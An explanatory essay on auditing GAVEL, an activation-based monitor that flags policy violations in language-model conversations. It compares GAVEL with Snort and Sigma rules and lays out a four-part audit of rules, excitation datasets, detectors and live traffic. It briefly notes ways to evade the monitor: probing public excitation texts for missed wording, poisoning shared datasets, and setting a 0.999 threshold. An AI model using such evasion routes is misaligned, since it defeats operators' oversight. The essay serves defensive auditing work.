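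`rule fake_tax_tool { strings: $a = "tax refund" $b = "card number" condition: $a and $b }`

The rule fires on any file that contains both strings, so it would also fire on a genuine tax form that contains them. A reader can see this problem in the rule, and anyone with a copy of the form can reproduce the false alarm. Once somebody corrects the rule, other organisations can get the correction by installing the new version.

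With GAVEL, a false alarm may come from the rule or from one organisation's detector. If a company reports that the tax scam rule flags its invoices, other companies may not be able to reproduce the fault on their models. The maintainer might then narrow a good rule to suit one badly calibrated detector, causing everyone else to miss violations. A useful report would need to include the model version, the element list, the layers, the thresholds and the conversation. GAVEL's own false positive rates differ between experiments on the same model, which shows why these details are needed.

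Sigma is a better comparison because its rules also depend on local equipment. A Sigma rule describes suspicious events in a general format, and each organisation converts it into a search for its own logging system. For example, a rule might check for certain words in the command that started a program. The conversion has to use the field name under which the local system stores commands, and if the organisation doesn't log commands, the rule can never fire.

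Converting a Sigma rule is similar to converting the word "threaten" into a detector for a particular model, but the Sigma conversion is much easier to inspect. An engineer can look up which log field contains the command, then run a test command to see whether it appears there. The part of a model that represents "threaten" can't be looked up, so the engineer has to estimate the detector's errors from examples, and the estimate may not hold for other kinds of text.

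Sigma's format also has fields for a rule's status, severity and known sources of false alarms. GAVEL's published syntax contains only an action and a condition. A format suitable for sharing could add the version of each element definition, the models people have tested the rule on, and the conversations it wrongly flags.

Opponents in both fields can read what rule authors publish. A criminal who knows that a Snort rule looks for "refund-claim.php" can rename the file. Evading GAVEL takes more work, but public excitation texts would help an attacker build a similar detector for an open model and then search for wording it misses.

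Another risk is that a contributor to a shared dataset mislabels some threats as harmless requests, and everyone who trains on the file inherits the error. Reviewers can often tell what a change to a Snort rule will do by reading it. They can also read a change to an excitation dataset, but they'd have to retrain and test a detector to learn its effect.

### Adoption so far

Rozenfeld and colleagues have announced open-source code, datasets and GAVEL Studio, an interactive tool for writing and managing rules. In the paper's abstract, they describe the code and datasets as available, but in the reproducibility statement they still promise to release the complete excitation datasets and rule sets. Anyone reproducing the main experiment may therefore need to check that their files are complete.

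The GAVEL paper and slides describe contributions from a wider community as a future aim. SC Media's report on GAVEL's Black Hat presentation similarly described an open collection of elements and rules as the project's goal. Organisations could in principle also share the paired examples that train the company-policy probes in *AASE*, in the same way as GAVEL's excitation texts.

A slide by Rozenfeld and colleagues shows a rule set labelled "Gov. Standard v1.0" alongside rules from the community and from a private company. The label illustrates how an official government standard might fit into the system and doesn't refer to a published one.

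A regulator that adopted such a standard would have to specify the rules, a test, and the required detection and false alarm rates on that test. It would also have to have someone check that the operator's deployed system meets those rates. If it only required every chatbot to run "stop if threaten and taxation", an operator could set the threshold for "threaten" at 0.999 and comply with the text, but the rule would hardly ever fire.

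### An audit in four parts

Because GAVEL keeps its policy, examples, detector and rule apart, an auditor can check each against the one it is supposed to match:

| What the auditor compares | Evidence needed | What a pass leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against policy | The policy, the element definitions and sample cases with agreed verdicts | Whether the detector finds the elements |
| Definition against examples | The excitation texts, the model's revisions and independent human labels | Whether the detector learned the definition or a shortcut |
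| Detector against labelled tokens | Realistic conversations in which people have marked each element, plus the thresholds in use | How the elements combine in ordinary traffic |
| Whole system against real conversations | A sample of flagged and unflagged traffic, and staged violations | Whether the result holds after a change of model, rule or users |

#### The rule and the policy

An auditor can check a rule without running a model. For example, GAVEL's rule against an assistant producing racist content requires "create content", "ethnoracial identity" and either "threaten" or "spread hate speech". These four elements can be present or absent in 16 combinations, and the rule fires on three of them.

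One of the other 13 contains hate speech and ethnoracial identity but not "create content", which is defined as structured content such as articles. If the model insults an ethnic group in an ordinary chat reply, the rule as written lets it through. An operator may want the rule to cover only people who use the model to write propaganda, but then it doesn't enforce the broader policy.

The auditor should also compare the formula with any description of it in words. Rozenfeld and colleagues explain the result for covert medical marketing by saying that GAVEL detects trust-building together with healthcare topics, but their formula also requires deception or promotion. An operator who copied the description instead of the formula would get a much broader rule, which could stop a model that gave honest medical advice in a reassuring tone.

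#### The definition and the examples

An auditor can then check whether the excitation texts match the definitions. GAVEL defines "download or install" as telling the user to download or install software, and "go somewhere" as telling the user to go somewhere physically, such as to travel or meet in person. These definitions don't overlap, but careless examples could still mix the two. "Go to our website and install the update" belongs under "download or install", because visiting a website isn't physical travel.

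The definition of "personal information" is less clear. It covers the presence of sensitive personal data, while "provide or give" covers instructions to supply information such as personal details. "Tell me your date of birth" is an instruction to provide something, but it contains no date of birth, so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether personal information is present. The e-commerce rule requires both personal information and a directive, so how this is settled may determine whether the rule fires when a scammer asks for a customer's details or only after the details appear.

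An auditor can read a dataset of 300 short texts in perhaps an hour, so there is little reason to check only a sample. Reviewers should label the texts without knowing which dataset they came from. One of GAVEL's examples of a threat is "If you don't come now I will get angry." A reviewer might well label it as both a threat and "go somewhere", revealing an overlap that can't be seen from its single training label.

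The auditor also has to check the model's revisions for threats that the model softened or refused to write.

#### The detector and the labelled tokens

To audit the detector, people have to mark where each element appears in realistic conversations, and they need to agree on what to mark. In "You will regret this unless you pay me", the threat arguably covers the whole sentence, even though the first two words are harmless by themselves. A practical method is to mark the whole sentence, then count a detection anywhere inside it as correct and a detection outside any marked text as a false alarm.

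GAVEL records the tokens that trigger a rule, which makes this check easier. In one published example from a tax scam, the coloured tokens show trust-building, taxation and personal information. The tax scam rule requires "threaten", which isn't shown. The excerpt is from the middle of the conversation, so the threat may well appear elsewhere, but an auditor would have to find it before accepting that the rule fired for the right reason.

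The labelled conversations must also include cases that resemble the element but aren't examples of it, such as quoted threats and polite reminders. If every threat in the test has a deadline and nothing else does, a detector that responds to deadlines rather than threats could still do well.

#### The whole system and real conversations

Reviewers can estimate false alarms by reading a random sample of flagged conversations and another of all traffic. Missed violations are much harder to find. Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 violations, and the system catches 950 while flagging about 1% of all traffic. The other 50 are spread over roughly 990,000 unflagged conversations, so a reviewer reading those at random would find about one violation per 20,000 conversations.

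An auditor can get a better estimate by adding staged violations written by people who haven't seen the excitation texts. User complaints and a second monitor can also reveal missed cases, though both tend to catch some kinds more easily than others.

A system can fail this last check even if its parts pass the other three. Suppose an online shop adopts the rule against tax scams. The auditor compares the rule with a list of typical scams and tax questions and finds no errors. The definitions match the examples, and the detector makes no mistakes on the labelled conversations.

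The shop then runs the system on 10,000 permitted conversations. In 300 of them the assistant mentions tax, and in 200 it warns a customer of legal action over an unpaid bill, which fits the definition of "threaten". If the two were independent, about six conversations would contain both. But many of the shop's customers are businesses with overdue invoices that include sales tax, so 150 conversations contain both. The rule flags all 150, even though the detector identified both concepts correctly. Checking the rule against the policy could have exposed this only if someone had thought to include an overdue invoice among the sample cases.

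A whole system can pass its audit even when one of its detectors picks up the wrong concept. A "threaten" detector that responds to deadlines rather than threats might work well in a shop where scammers always set deadlines and staff never do. Another company that reused the detector could get false alarms on every reminder about a delivery date.
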